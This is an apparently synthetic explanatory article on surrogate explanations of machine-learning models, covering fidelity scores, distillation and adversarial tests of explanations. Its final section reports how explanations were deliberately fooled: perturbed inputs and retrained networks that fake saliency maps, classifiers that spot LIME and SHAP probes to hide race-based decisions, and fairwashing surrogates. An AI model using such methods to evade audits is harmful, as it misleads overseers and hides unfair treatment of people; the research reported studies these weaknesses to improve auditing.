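# Testing Surrogate Explanations with Inputs Designed to Fool the Original Model

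## What is a surrogate explanation, and what would it have to get right?

A surrogate explanation is an account of how a machine-learning model works that comes from studying a second, simpler model in its place. The model being explained is the original model, typically a neural network too large for anyone to read, and the simpler one is the surrogate model. Researchers fit the surrogate to the original's outputs, or substitute it for part of the original, and then inspect it, because a person can understand a short decision tree or a list of weighted words. Most of this work is post-hoc, meaning that it explains models that have already been trained. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes explanations in general as simplified and possibly imprecise approximations of a model's inner workings. A surrogate is an approximation with its own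 inner workings, so a finding about it is only a hypothesis about the original until someone checks it on the original.

### What a small network computes

Take a classifier for handwritten digits. Its input is an image of 784 grey pixels and its output is ten scores, one per digit, of which the highest wins. A simple neural network for the job is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer, that is, one row of intermediate units between the pixels and the scores. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, study exactly such a network and write it as

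$$f(x) = \phi(xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2.$$

Here $x$ is the list of pixel values. $W_1$ is a table of weights with one column per hidden unit, so $xW_1$ gives each unit a weighted sum of all the pixels, and $b_1$ adds a constant to each sum. The function $\phi$ then acts on each unit separately. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. $W_2$ and $b_2$ combine the hidden units into the ten scores. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit a large set of labelled examples.

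Without $\phi$, the two tables would multiply into one that shows how much each pixel counts towards each digit. But $\phi$ makes a pixel's effect depend on which hidden units are switched on, which in turn depends on all the other pixels. A network with 100 hidden units has 79,400 weights and up to $2^{100}$ on-off patterns, each with its own linear formula.

Examining a network's units one by one is of limited help. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) found that the digit images that most strongly activated a single unit shared a visible trait, such as a round lower stroke, but the images that most strongly activated a random mixture of units shared traits that were just as clear. In language models, single neurons often respond to many unrelated things. This is likely because the network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons,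 so it spreads each concept across many of them, as explained in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. The weights are also not unique. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) points out that the function stays the same if the neurons are reordered, or if a neuron's input weights are scaled up and its output weights are scaled down to match.

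### Kinds of surrogate

A global surrogate covers the original's behaviour over its whole range of inputs. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes an early example, TREPAN, a 1995 algorithm that turns a trained network into a decision tree. TREPAN labels the training examples with the network's answers, then looks for the question that best separates them. When examples run short, it generates more inputs for the network to label. In the experiments, each tree had at most 15 questions. On four data sets, including heart disease and congressional voting records, the trees gave the same answer as the network in 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. That percentage measures fidelity, which is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the original's on a stated set of inputs.

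Fidelity is different from accuracy, as one of the four data sets shows. On a task about DNA promoters, the tree was right in 87.6% of cases but agreed with the network in only 85.7%, so it must have been right in some cases where the network was wrong. That is welcome in a classifier, but it is a defect in an explanation of the network, because the network's mistakes are part of what needs explaining.

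The same idea works with other stand-ins. Training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another is called distillation, and *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) treats "global surrogate" and "distilled model" as synonyms. The student can be a tree or a small network. Much distillation aims only for a model that takes less compute to run, so the result doesn't need to be interpretable.

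Local surrogates give up on the whole and explain one output at a time. The best known method is LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?* To explain why a classifier $f$ put a text $x$ in some class, LIME makes many variants of the text by deleting words at random, runs $f$ on each variant, and fits a linear model $g$ to the results by making

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

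as small as it can. In this sum $z$ is a variant, $z'$ is the list of which words it still contains, and $\pi_x(z)$ is a weight that shrinks as the variant gets further from $x$. A cap on the number of words in $g$ keeps the answer short. What comes out is an attribution for each word, a score for how much it contributes to the output.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. For one post, the explanation highlighted words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are in the atheism class. They caution that a fit that holds near one input may not hold elsewhere, and that the method's features cannot express some behaviour. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a list of present and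 absent image patches cannot explain why.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, puts TREPAN, distillation and LIME in a single line of work. More recent surrogates stand in for pieces of a network. A language model is a stack of layers in which attention, the part that moves information between words, alternates with MLPs like the one above. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replace one MLP layer with a transcoder, a much wider layer that receives the same input $x$:

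$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Training penalizes both squared error against the real layer's output and total activation in $z$, so that only a few units are active at a time. These units, called features, tend to be easier to name than neurons. One that Dunefsky and colleagues examined responded mainly to the endings of Polish surnames. However, transcoders need many units. Those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 each. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from one layer and contributes to the output of every later MLP. They combine these transcoders into a "replacement model" that they study as a proxy for the whole original model.

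### Same outputs, same responses, same steps

Someone who explains the original model through a surrogate may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the surrogate gives the same outputs. A stronger claim is that it responds in the same way when the inputs change. The strongest is that it reaches its outputs by the same internal steps. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with each other at roughly the same levels, and reports that models that give the same answer often differ in which parts of the prompt produced it.

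A toy example shows how a surrogate can match the original model's outputs but respond differently when the input changes. Two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Suppose this small network is the original, and someone fits a straight line to it using only positive numbers. The best line is $g(x) = x$, which matches the network perfectly on those numbers. If the input then changes from 3 to −3, the original's output stays at 3 but the surrogate's drops to −3. Negative numbers are out of distribution for this surrogate, meaning they are unlike the data used to fit it. If the line had matched on every possible number, it would also have matched under every change, since a changed input is just another input. But people can only measure agreement on a sample, which may not include the changed inputs.

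Even if a surrogate agrees with the original model on every input, it may reach its outputs by different steps. Olah gives the example of sorting algorithms. Bubble sort runs along the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, until none are left. It turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 3, 1, then 2, 1, 3, then 1, 2, 3. Selection sort finds the smallest number in the list and swaps it into first place, then finds the smallest remaining number for second place, and so on. It gets from 3, 2, 1 to 1, 2, 3 in one swap. Both algorithms sort every list correctly, so no input can make their outputs differ.

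To tell the two algorithms apart, we have to change the list while they are sorting it. If we overwrite the first number with a 5 after each algorithm's first pass, bubble sort holds 5, 1, 3 and goes on to return 1, 3, 5. Selection sort holds 5, 2, 3 and returns the list unsorted, because it never checks the first position again.

Two trained models can also compute the same function in different ways. A random forest classifies by collecting votes from many decision trees, while a single tree follows one chain of questions. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Schiffer showed how to compile any random forest into one tree that computes exactly the same function.

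This matters because people move from the weakest claim to the strongest without noticing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, surveyed how researchers evaluate explanations and found that much of the work relies on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The sorting example refutes one half of that assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg also distinguish faithfulness, which is whether an explanation describes what actually produces the model's outputs, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. Their worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a plausible but unfaithful explanation for it.

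*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) takes the view, common in the philosophy of science, that explaining something means identifying what makes a difference to it and being able to answer questions about what would happen if things were different. On that view, matching the original's outputs is not enough for a surrogate to explain it. The surrogate must at least respond to changes as the original does. Whether it also takes the same steps is harder to pin down, because steps exist at many levels of detail. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) represents bubble sort as a causal model with a variable for every intermediate value, then simplifies it in stages to a map from unsorted lists to sorted ones. At that last level, bubble sort and selection sort are the same, so anyone who claims that a surrogate takes the original's steps has to specify the level of detail.

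Layer-by-layer replacements have fewer ways to go wrong here. Olah observes that if two sorting algorithms had to agree on the contents of memory after every step, they would probably have to be the same algorithm. A transcoder similarly has to match the real network after every layer. But he shows in a toy model that a transcoder can still diverge from the layer it replaces.

### The test

An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or an internal component, made to see how it affects the output. An example is overwriting the first number in a half-sorted list. An ablation is an intervention that removes something or replaces it with a neutral or unrelated value, as LIME does when it deletes words.

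An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term for images with changes almost too small to see, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) still defines it by closeness to the unaltered sample. For testing an explanation, the changes can be noticeable, as long as a person would still give the same answer as for the unaltered input.

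Transfer occurs when an input built to fool one model also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues altered digit images until a linear classifier got every one of them wrong, then gave the same images to a network with two hidden layers. The network misclassified 35.9% of them. Random noise of about the same size caused it no errors, so the direction of the change was responsible. The linear classifier had not been fitted to the network; the two had only learned from the same digits. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, call transfer across architectures and training sets the most intriguing fact about adversarial examples. It also makes surrogates harder to test, because some transfer will occur whether or not the surrogate is good.

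With these terms in hand, the test has four steps:

1. Read the surrogate, and state what drives the original's answer if the surrogate is right.
2. Derive a change to the input that should alter the original's answer, and write down the expected result.
3. Apply the change and run the original on the altered input.
4. Compare the result with the prediction and with controls, such as random changes of equal size, changes to parts of the input that the surrogate treats as unimportant, and changes derived from an unrelated model trained on the same data.

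Belrose and Rigg explain the reasoning behind this test for their own surrogates, which are linear and quadratic formulas fitted to the digit network. If attacks built on the formulas also fool the network, that is evidence that the formulas capture its behaviour out of distribution. The test directly checks whether a surrogate gives the same responses as the original. It checks only indirectly whether the two follow the same steps, since two sorting algorithms that take different steps would always pass it against each other. Ameisen and colleagues want to know about steps, so they also intervene on the network's internal activity.

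In the newsgroup example, the difficulty of the test depends on how the input is changed. LIME's explanation counts "Posting" as a sign of atheism, so deleting the word from that post should lower the atheism score, and deleting a word with no weight should do little. This test is easy to pass because LIME fitted its linear model to deletions from that same post. A harder test would insert "Posting" into a message about Christianity and predict that the score moves towards atheism. A local surrogate isn't meant to cover other messages. But Ribeiro and colleagues conclude from theirs that nobody should trust this classifier, and only the harder kind of test could count against that general conclusion.

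## What does a fidelity score measure, and what does it leave out?

Researchers usually judge a surrogate by a single number, its fidelity score. This score is direct evidence about only the weakest of the three claims, that the surrogate gives the same outputs as the original model, and only for the inputs used to calculate it.

### The usual scores

For a classifier, the simplest score is the agreement rate, which is the share of inputs on which the original $f$ and the surrogate $g$ choose the same class:

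$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\{f(x_i)=g(x_i)\}.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the two choices match and 0 when they differ. TREPAN's percentages were agreement rates. This score ignores confidence, so the two models count as agreeing even if the original gives "cat" a probability of 51% and the surrogate gives it 99%.

KL divergence takes the probabilities into account. For one input, it is

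$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_j p_j\log\frac{p_j}{q_j},$$

where $p_j$ is the original's probability for class $j$ and $q_j$ is the surrogate's. Averaging over inputs gives the score. It is zero when the probabilities are identical, so lower is better. In the cat example, with "dog" as the only other class, it comes to 1.57. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives 0.62, so a reported KL divergence means little unless its direction is known. Between close models the direction hardly matters: if the surrogate's probabilities were 55% and 45%, both versions would give 0.003. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) makes the same point about training, where the choice of direction affects the result only if the two models differ significantly.

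Other scores suit models that output a number, such as a price. Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, use a normalised error:

$$1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|f(x_i)-g(x_i)|}{\max(|f(x_i)|,|g(x_i)|)}.$$

An original output of 100 and a surrogate output of 90 give an error of 0.1 for that input. Outputs of 0.1 and 0.2 give an error of 0.5, although they are much closer together, so small differences can produce large errors for models whose outputs are often near zero.

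More common is the explained variance,

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-g(x))^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}.$$

The numerator is the average squared difference between the two models' outputs, and the denominator is the variance of the original's outputs. A perfect match scores 1, a surrogate that always outputs the original's average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The fraction subtracted from 1 is the unexplained share of the variance, which is 0.04 when $R^2$ is 0.96. Because of the denominator, errors of the same size can produce different scores. A surrogate that is typically off by 1 scores 0.99 on inputs where the original's outputs have a standard deviation of 10, but only 0.75 where the standard deviation is 2.

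### What the scores are good for

Anyone who can run both the surrogate and the original model can compute fidelity scores, without seeing the original's weights or asking people to judge explanations. Very different surrogates can also be compared on the same scale. Munoz and colleagues argue that a single-number summary of behaviour suits automated systems that monitor models in use.

Fidelity scores are also good at exposing bad surrogates. The claim that a surrogate takes the same steps as the original model, or responds the same way to changes in the input, implies that it also gives the same outputs. A poor match on ordinary inputs is therefore evidence against all three claims.

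Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, defines the linearity score $\lambda(f)$ of a network as the $R^2$ between the network and the linear formula that best imitates it. In his first experiment, a network learned the curve $y = x\sin x$ from noisy examples with $x$ between −4 and 4, and fitted it well ($R^2 = 0.98$). The curve has the same height at $x$ and $-x$, so the best straight line through it is flat. Someone who looked only at the line's slope would conclude that $x$ has no effect on the network's output. The linearity score was −0.01, low enough to reject that explanation. The score also shows that no other line would have done better, because least squares calculates the best line directly.

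### An average over chosen inputs

A high score is harder to interpret. All of these scores are averages over a chosen set of inputs, and an average doesn't show whether the errors are concentrated in one part of that set. If a surrogate agrees with a loan model on 97% of 10,000 applications, the 300 disagreements could be scattered at random or could be every application from one small town. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) therefore advises researchers to report coverage, the fraction of test cases where the local fit is acceptable, and to flag regions where a global surrogate is unreliable.

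Even if the errors don't cluster, the inputs may be of the wrong kind. Take two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that each follow a standard Gaussian (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and have a correlation of 0.98. The original computes $f = x_1$. The surrogate sees only $x_2$, and its best fit is $g = 0.98x_2$. The average squared gap is

$$\mathbb{E}[(x_1-0.98x_2)^2] = 1 - 0.98^2 = 0.04,$$

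and the variance of $f$ is 1, so $R^2$ is 0.96.

If we now raise $x_2$ by 3 and leave $x_1$ unchanged, the surrogate predicts that the output will rise by $0.98 \times 3 = 2.94$, but the original model's output does not change. The two inputs are like two thermometers in the same room, with only the first wired to the heating. Their readings nearly always match, so a formula based on the second predicts the heating very well until someone warms the second thermometer in their hand.

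A larger test set would not reveal the problem. For a given $x_1$, $x_2$ has a standard deviation of only 0.2, so ordinary data will never contain a shift of 3, which is 15 standard deviations. If we add 3 to every $x_2$ in the same test set and recompute the score with the same models and formula, $R^2$ drops from 0.96 to −7.68.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) puts this in general form. It treats an explanation $e$ as a surrogate that answers questions about a network, and scores it by its expected error,

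$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\left[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\,S_e(q)\big)\right].$$

Here $q$ is a question, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the true answer for the network $\mathfrak{C}$, $S_e(q)$ is the surrogate's answer, and $D$ measures the error. The distribution $\mu$ determines how often each question is asked. An ordinary fidelity score includes only questions about what the network outputs on unmodified data. A different $\mu$ could include questions about what the network would output if someone changed one feature and held the others fixed.

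The main concern of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is that several incompatible explanations can reach the same lowest error. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of exactly 1, the surrogates "$x_1$" and "$x_2$" would tie on every observation, and more data of the same kind would never separate them, but one question about changing $x_2$ alone would. When some surrogate answers every question perfectly, dropping questions from $\mu$ can never reduce the number of perfect surrogates, and may increase it. Researchers choose $\mu$, and the paper requires only that they declare it.

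The strictest standard of fidelity requires the surrogate to give the same output as the original model on every possible input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* distinguishes this from a match on a finite set of points. The single tree compiled from a random forest meets the strictest standard. How hard this is depends strongly on the kinds of model involved, and one compromise is to require equality only within a region of interest.

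### Faithful to the model or to the task

TREPAN's tree for DNA promoters showed that fidelity and accuracy can differ, and Eshbaugh tested by how much. For each of several data sets, he trained a neural network, a linear surrogate that imitates the network, and a linear baseline that learns directly from the data. The figures for insurance costs come from the current version of his paper, and those for concrete strength and California house prices come from an earlier version.

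| Data set | Linearity score | Network, $R^2$ on the task | Linear baseline, $R^2$ on the task | Linear surrogate, $R^2$ on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Concrete strength | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| House prices | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

In all three cases the surrogate predicts the real outcome worse than the baseline. In the concrete example, it reproduces two thirds of the variation in the network's outputs but none of the network's advantage over linear regression, so it cannot explain that advantage.

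Part of this result is guaranteed, because the baseline is by definition the linear formula that fits the data best. On the data used for fitting, no other linear formula can beat it, including one that imitates a very accurate network. The result is still informative because it shows how high the linearity score can be even when the advantage disappears. The insurance row is the most striking and also the oddest. If all of its scores came from the data used for fitting, a gap of 0.11 between baseline and surrogate would mean that adding a linear correction to the network's output would raise its $R^2$ from 0.87 to 0.98. That is a large gain from a simple correction, so some of the gap may come from how this network was trained or scored.

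Eshbaugh also trained a house-price network on only the middle 80% of the income range and then tested it on the extremes. Switching the test inputs from the middle range to the poorest tenth more than halved the linearity score, from about 0.65 to 0.29. For the richest tenth, the score was about the same as in the middle range, but the more accurate model was different. The network was clearly better at predicting prices in the middle range, with a typical error of 0.52 against the surrogate's 0.72. For the richest tenth, the surrogate was better, with a typical error of 0.84 against the network's 0.93.

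Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, prove a similar point for distillation in a small mathematical model. A student learns to imitate a teacher that has learned its task imperfectly, because the true rule depends on a hidden factor the teacher cannot represent. As that factor gets stronger, the student's training doesn't change, so its error against the teacher stays the same while its error on the true task grows. They present this as a warning to people who monitor distillation only by how well the student imitates the teacher, but the growing error on the true task is not a defect if the student is only meant to explain the teacher.

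Neither a surrogate's performance on the task nor its fit to the original shows whether it works in the same way as the original. Suppose the true task in the two-thermometer example is to report $x_1$. The surrogate then has an $R^2$ of 0.96 against both the original and the truth, but it is still wrong about which thermometer the original uses.

### How closely students match their teachers

Most surrogates are simpler than the original model, so some mismatch is expected. Distillation allows a cleaner test because the student can have the same architecture as the teacher. The student could then match the teacher perfectly, because it would do so if it had the same weights.

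Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that students often fall well short of matching their teachers. They began with an easy case, a small network trained on 200 images to read digits. A student of the same design, trained on the teacher's answers to a very large set of handwritten characters, agreed with it on over 99% of test images. They then tried a 56-layer network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes. Its student agreed with it less than 80% of the time, even after they added 50,000 synthetic images to the training set.

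Limited capacity could not be the main reason the student differed from the teacher, since the two networks were identical in design, and other architectures and data sets gave similar results. Using more varied training images, to leave less room for a student to match the teacher on all of them and still differ elsewhere, helped only a little. The student often failed to match the teacher even on the images it was trained on. In a simplified experiment with a 20-layer network, agreement on the training images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000.

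To find out why, Stanton and colleagues started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's share was 25% or less, the student settled on a poor solution. At 37.5%, its agreement with the teacher rose to nearly 100%. A perfect imitation existed, but ordinary training from a random start didn't find it. So a low fidelity score for a neural-network surrogate may only mean that training failed to find a good match, whereas for a linear surrogate it means that no linear formula fits.

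Stanton and colleagues also ran a useful control for high scores. Two models that are 75% and 95% accurate must agree on at least 70% of inputs, even if they are unrelated, because both are usually right. So they trained a second student on an unrelated teacher and measured its agreement with the first teacher. It often did nearly as well as the student trained to imitate the first teacher. We learn little about a particular network from an 85% agreement rate if a student of some other network reaches 84%.

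Later studies have found the same gap. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) found that, on individual inputs, students usually exaggerate the teacher's confidence, even on training data and even when they have the teacher's architecture. An agreement rate would miss this when the top choice stays the same, but KL divergence would detect it. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, also never saw complete agreement. Stanton and colleagues had found that students that match the teacher more closely are not always more accurate. Lanzillotta and colleagues revise that conclusion, having found that when students had less data than the teacher, the gain from distillation rose and fell with agreement. With a tenth of the training images for a 100-class task, distillation raised accuracy from 35% to 61%.

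The link looks weaker in language models. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. A student's performance had no significant relation to how often it gave the teacher's answer on four of the sets, and a negative relation on the other two. Similarity between the student's and teacher's written reasoning had no significant relation to performance on any of the six. They conclude that distillation can pass on the ability to do a task without the teacher's way of reasoning. The evidence for this is indirect, because their similarity measure counts shared words and phrases, and a student could follow the teacher's argument in different words. A second measure, based on the overall meaning of the texts, gave nearly the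 same ranking.

Written reasoning is still output, so it may not show how a model computes its answer. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) looked inside the language model GPT2 and its distilled version DistilGPT2 while both continued number sequences hidden in short texts. They ablated attention heads and MLP layers in turn and kept those whose removal cut the model's preference for the right number by at least 20%. The remaining components form a circuit, the part of the network that carries out the task. GPT2's circuit included a head that attends to earlier, similar items in the sequence. DistilGPT2 had no equivalent head and relied more heavily on fewer components. The experiment used 100 examples, and some reorganisation was unavoidable because DistilGPT2 has half as many layers as GPT2. But Haskins and Adams saw similar changes in two other pairs of models, one of them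 with a teacher of 8 billion parameters.

Students can still inherit more than the teacher's answers. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) found that images built to fool a teacher fool its students more often than they fool an independently trained network, even when distillation has not made the students more accurate. But ordinary distillation doesn't require the student to use the teacher's method. The student is trained only on the teacher's outputs and, as *Circuit Distillation* (2025) points out, has to find its own way of producing them. That paper changes the training objective to also reward the student when its internal components behave like the teacher's corresponding components.

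## How have post-hoc explanations been manipulated, and what does that show?

The two-thermometer surrogate was wrong by accident, but researchers have also produced misleading explanations on purpose to find out which assumptions explanation methods depend on. Some altered the input or the model. Others exploited the artificial inputs that methods like LIME rely on, or picked a surrogate that made the original model look better than it was.

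### Altering the input

Many explanations of image classifiers are saliency maps, which mark each pixel by its importance. The simplest kind uses the gradient, meaning how fast the score $S$ of the predicted class would change if that pixel got slightly brighter. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for a change $\delta$ to an image $x$ that alters the map $I$ as much as possible:

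$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\,I(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

$D$ measures the difference between two maps, and the condition limits the change in each pixel to at most $\epsilon$ so that people don't notice the change. The predicted class also has to stay the same. In one example, the network still classified the image as a trailer truck, but the highlighted area of the map had moved to a cloud above the truck.

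Even random changes to an image had a large effect on its explanation. Ghorbani and colleagues randomly made each pixel 8 units brighter or darker in 512 photographs. For all three explanation methods they tried, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Designed changes of the same size altered the explanations far more.

The reason is curvature. A small change $\delta$ alters the gradient by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the table of second derivatives. A linear model has $H=0$, so its map never changes. For the slightly more complex model $S=g(w\cdot x)$, the importance of every pixel changes by the fraction

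$$\frac{(w\cdot\delta)\,g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}.$$

If each pixel changes by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $w\cdot\delta$ equals $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, so thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large one. In this model, these changes only make the whole map stronger or weaker. In a deep network, they can change the map's values by different amounts at different pixels, which alters which pixels stand out.

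Ghorbani and colleagues do not blame the saliency method. Each map correctly shows which pixels the network is most sensitive to for that exact image, and those sensitivities differ between the two images. An explanation of one image therefore does not necessarily hold for another that looks the same.

Later attacks need less access. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, used only a model's predictions and explanations, without seeing its weights. They found the class the model ranked second for a photograph, took an image the model confidently placed in that class, and faintly blended its most important pixels into the photograph. At one of their weakest settings, this changed the explanations by 89% on a vision transformer and 49% on ResNet-18, an older type of network. Confidence in the predicted class moved by less than 1.5% on average. But random noise at the same setting changed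 the explanations by 41% on the transformer and 42% on ResNet-18, so the attack added little on ResNet-18. When they blended in only 1% of the important features, noise changed ResNet-18's explanations more than the attack did.

A changed map does not necessarily deceive anyone. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021) point out in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* that people who use explanations also see the input and the prediction. Most people would be suspicious of a map that attributes the prediction "trailer truck" to a cloud, but they would find it harder to spot a wrong map of a medical scan.

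### Altering the model

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, changed the network instead of the images. They took three trained image classifiers, VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, and trained them further to produce different saliency maps while still classifying correctly. One version pushed the maps towards the edges of every image. On 10,000 images outside the training set, this worked for 82% to 97% of the maps from Grad-CAM, a widely used saliency method. Across all versions, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points.

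Making the maps point at a specific wrong object was harder. Heo and colleagues made pictures that contained both an elephant and a fire engine, and tried to swap the explanations for the two objects. When the explanations came from a method that passes relevance scores backwards through the layers, the swap worked in about 95% of test images on VGG19, about a third on ResNet50 and none on DenseNet121.

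The extra training might have changed which parts of the images the networks rely on, in which case the new maps would be correct. To check, Heo and colleagues disturbed parts of the images and measured how the predictions of an altered DenseNet121 changed. Disturbing the areas the old map ranked highest harmed the altered network's predictions about as much as the original network's. Disturbing the areas the new map ranked highest did less harm than disturbing random ones. So the altered network still relied on much the same parts of the image and the new map was wrong, which accuracy alone could not have shown.

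This experiment shows that a map can misrepresent what a network uses even when the network is accurate and the method is reputable. Two networks can classify the same images equally well and still have very different gradients, and all the methods tested depend on gradients in some form. Averaging makes manipulation harder. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, and Heo and colleagues could fool it convincingly only by reducing VGG19's accuracy by about 10%, even when they counted a prediction as correct if the right class was among the network's top five.

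### Exploiting LIME's artificial inputs

For tables of personal data, LIME can alter copies of an input by adding random noise to each feature separately, which breaks the links between features. In the thermometer example, the gap between the two readings has a standard deviation of 0.2. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each reading raises the gap's standard deviation to 1.43. About two thirds of the copies then have a gap of more than 0.6, which is three standard deviations in real data.

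Someone can therefore build a model that treats LIME's copies differently from real people. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) did this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* to test both methods. SHAP is a related method that takes its weights from game theory and makes copies by replacing some features with typical values. Their classifiers judged real records only by race or, for credit applications, by gender, but followed a harmless rule on inputs that looked artificial. One data set was COMPAS, which covers 6,172 defendants in Florida and their predicted risk of reoffending.

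| Data set | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Agreement with the biased rule on real records (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

"Misled" means the explanation no longer ranked race or gender first. The classifiers built to mislead LIME agreed with the biased rule on every real test record. SHAP was harder to mislead, partly because its attributions must add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, which tends to spread them over several features. When the harmless rule used two features, the success rate against SHAP fell to 67% on COMPAS and 71% on Communities and Crime.

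LIME was right about the inputs it used, because the classifier followed the harmless rule on them. A fidelity score computed on the same inputs would probably have been high. The explanation was still misleading because LIME relies on the false assumption that a model's answers to artificial inputs near a real person show how it treats that person.

### Choosing a flattering surrogate

A misleading explanation is possible even if nobody touches the inputs or the model. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, coined that term for promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values such as fairness. They imagined a company that has to explain its decisions to a group of people who have complained. The company looks for a simple surrogate that agrees with the original on most of the group but appears fairer. They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups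 in the rate of positive predictions:

$$\big|P(\hat y=1\mid s=1)-P(\hat y=1\mid s=0)\big|,$$

where $\hat y$ is the prediction and $s$ is the sensitive attribute, such as gender. On census data about income, the original model's gap was 0.13. They found a short list of rules that matched it on 90.8% of people and had a gap of only 0.058. On data about reoffending, the gap fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but fidelity was only 74.8%.

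A surrogate can have high fidelity and still hide a gap in approval rates between groups. Suppose a model approves 300 of 1,000 men and 170 of 1,000 women, a gap of 13 percentage points. A surrogate that gives the same answers but approves 130 more women has no gap. It differs from the original only on the decisions that created the gap, so it still agrees on 1,870 of the 2,000 people, a fidelity of 93.5%.

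Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, tested whether such surrogates could be detected. On four data sets, they found linear surrogates that were less than half as unfair as the original models, with fidelity above 92%, 96%, 81% and 90%. Fidelity was similar for people whose data had not been used to fit the surrogates. It also often stayed high when the surrogates were compared with other models. For example, one surrogate matched its neural network on 95% of people and three other kinds of model on 93% to 95%. The researchers conclude that neither fidelity nor a change in fidelity can reliably reveal fairwashing.

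They suggest measuring how much unfairness varies among all surrogates above a chosen fidelity. If the range is wide, a surrogate's fidelity does not establish how fair the original model is, and there is reason to suspect the choice of surrogate. The range was wider for the income data than for COMPAS, which is consistent with the finding that the income model was easier to fairwash.

An auditor who can run the original model on real records can also measure the gap without a surrogate. This would expose the classifiers of Slack and colleagues too, because their decisions on real people depended almost entirely on race or gender. Manipulated explanations are most dangerous when auditors use them in place of that check. The 2026 review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* cites a 2022 proof that fairwashing remains possible even when a model's predictions are public,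 as long as the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations.

### Deliberate deception and ordinary use

People found all these manipulations by looking for ways to mislead. One success refutes a guarantee that a method's explanations are always right, but it does not show how often they are wrong when nobody is trying to deceive. The 100% in the COMPAS experiment is the success rate of a classifier built to fool LIME, not LIME's error rate on ordinary classifiers.

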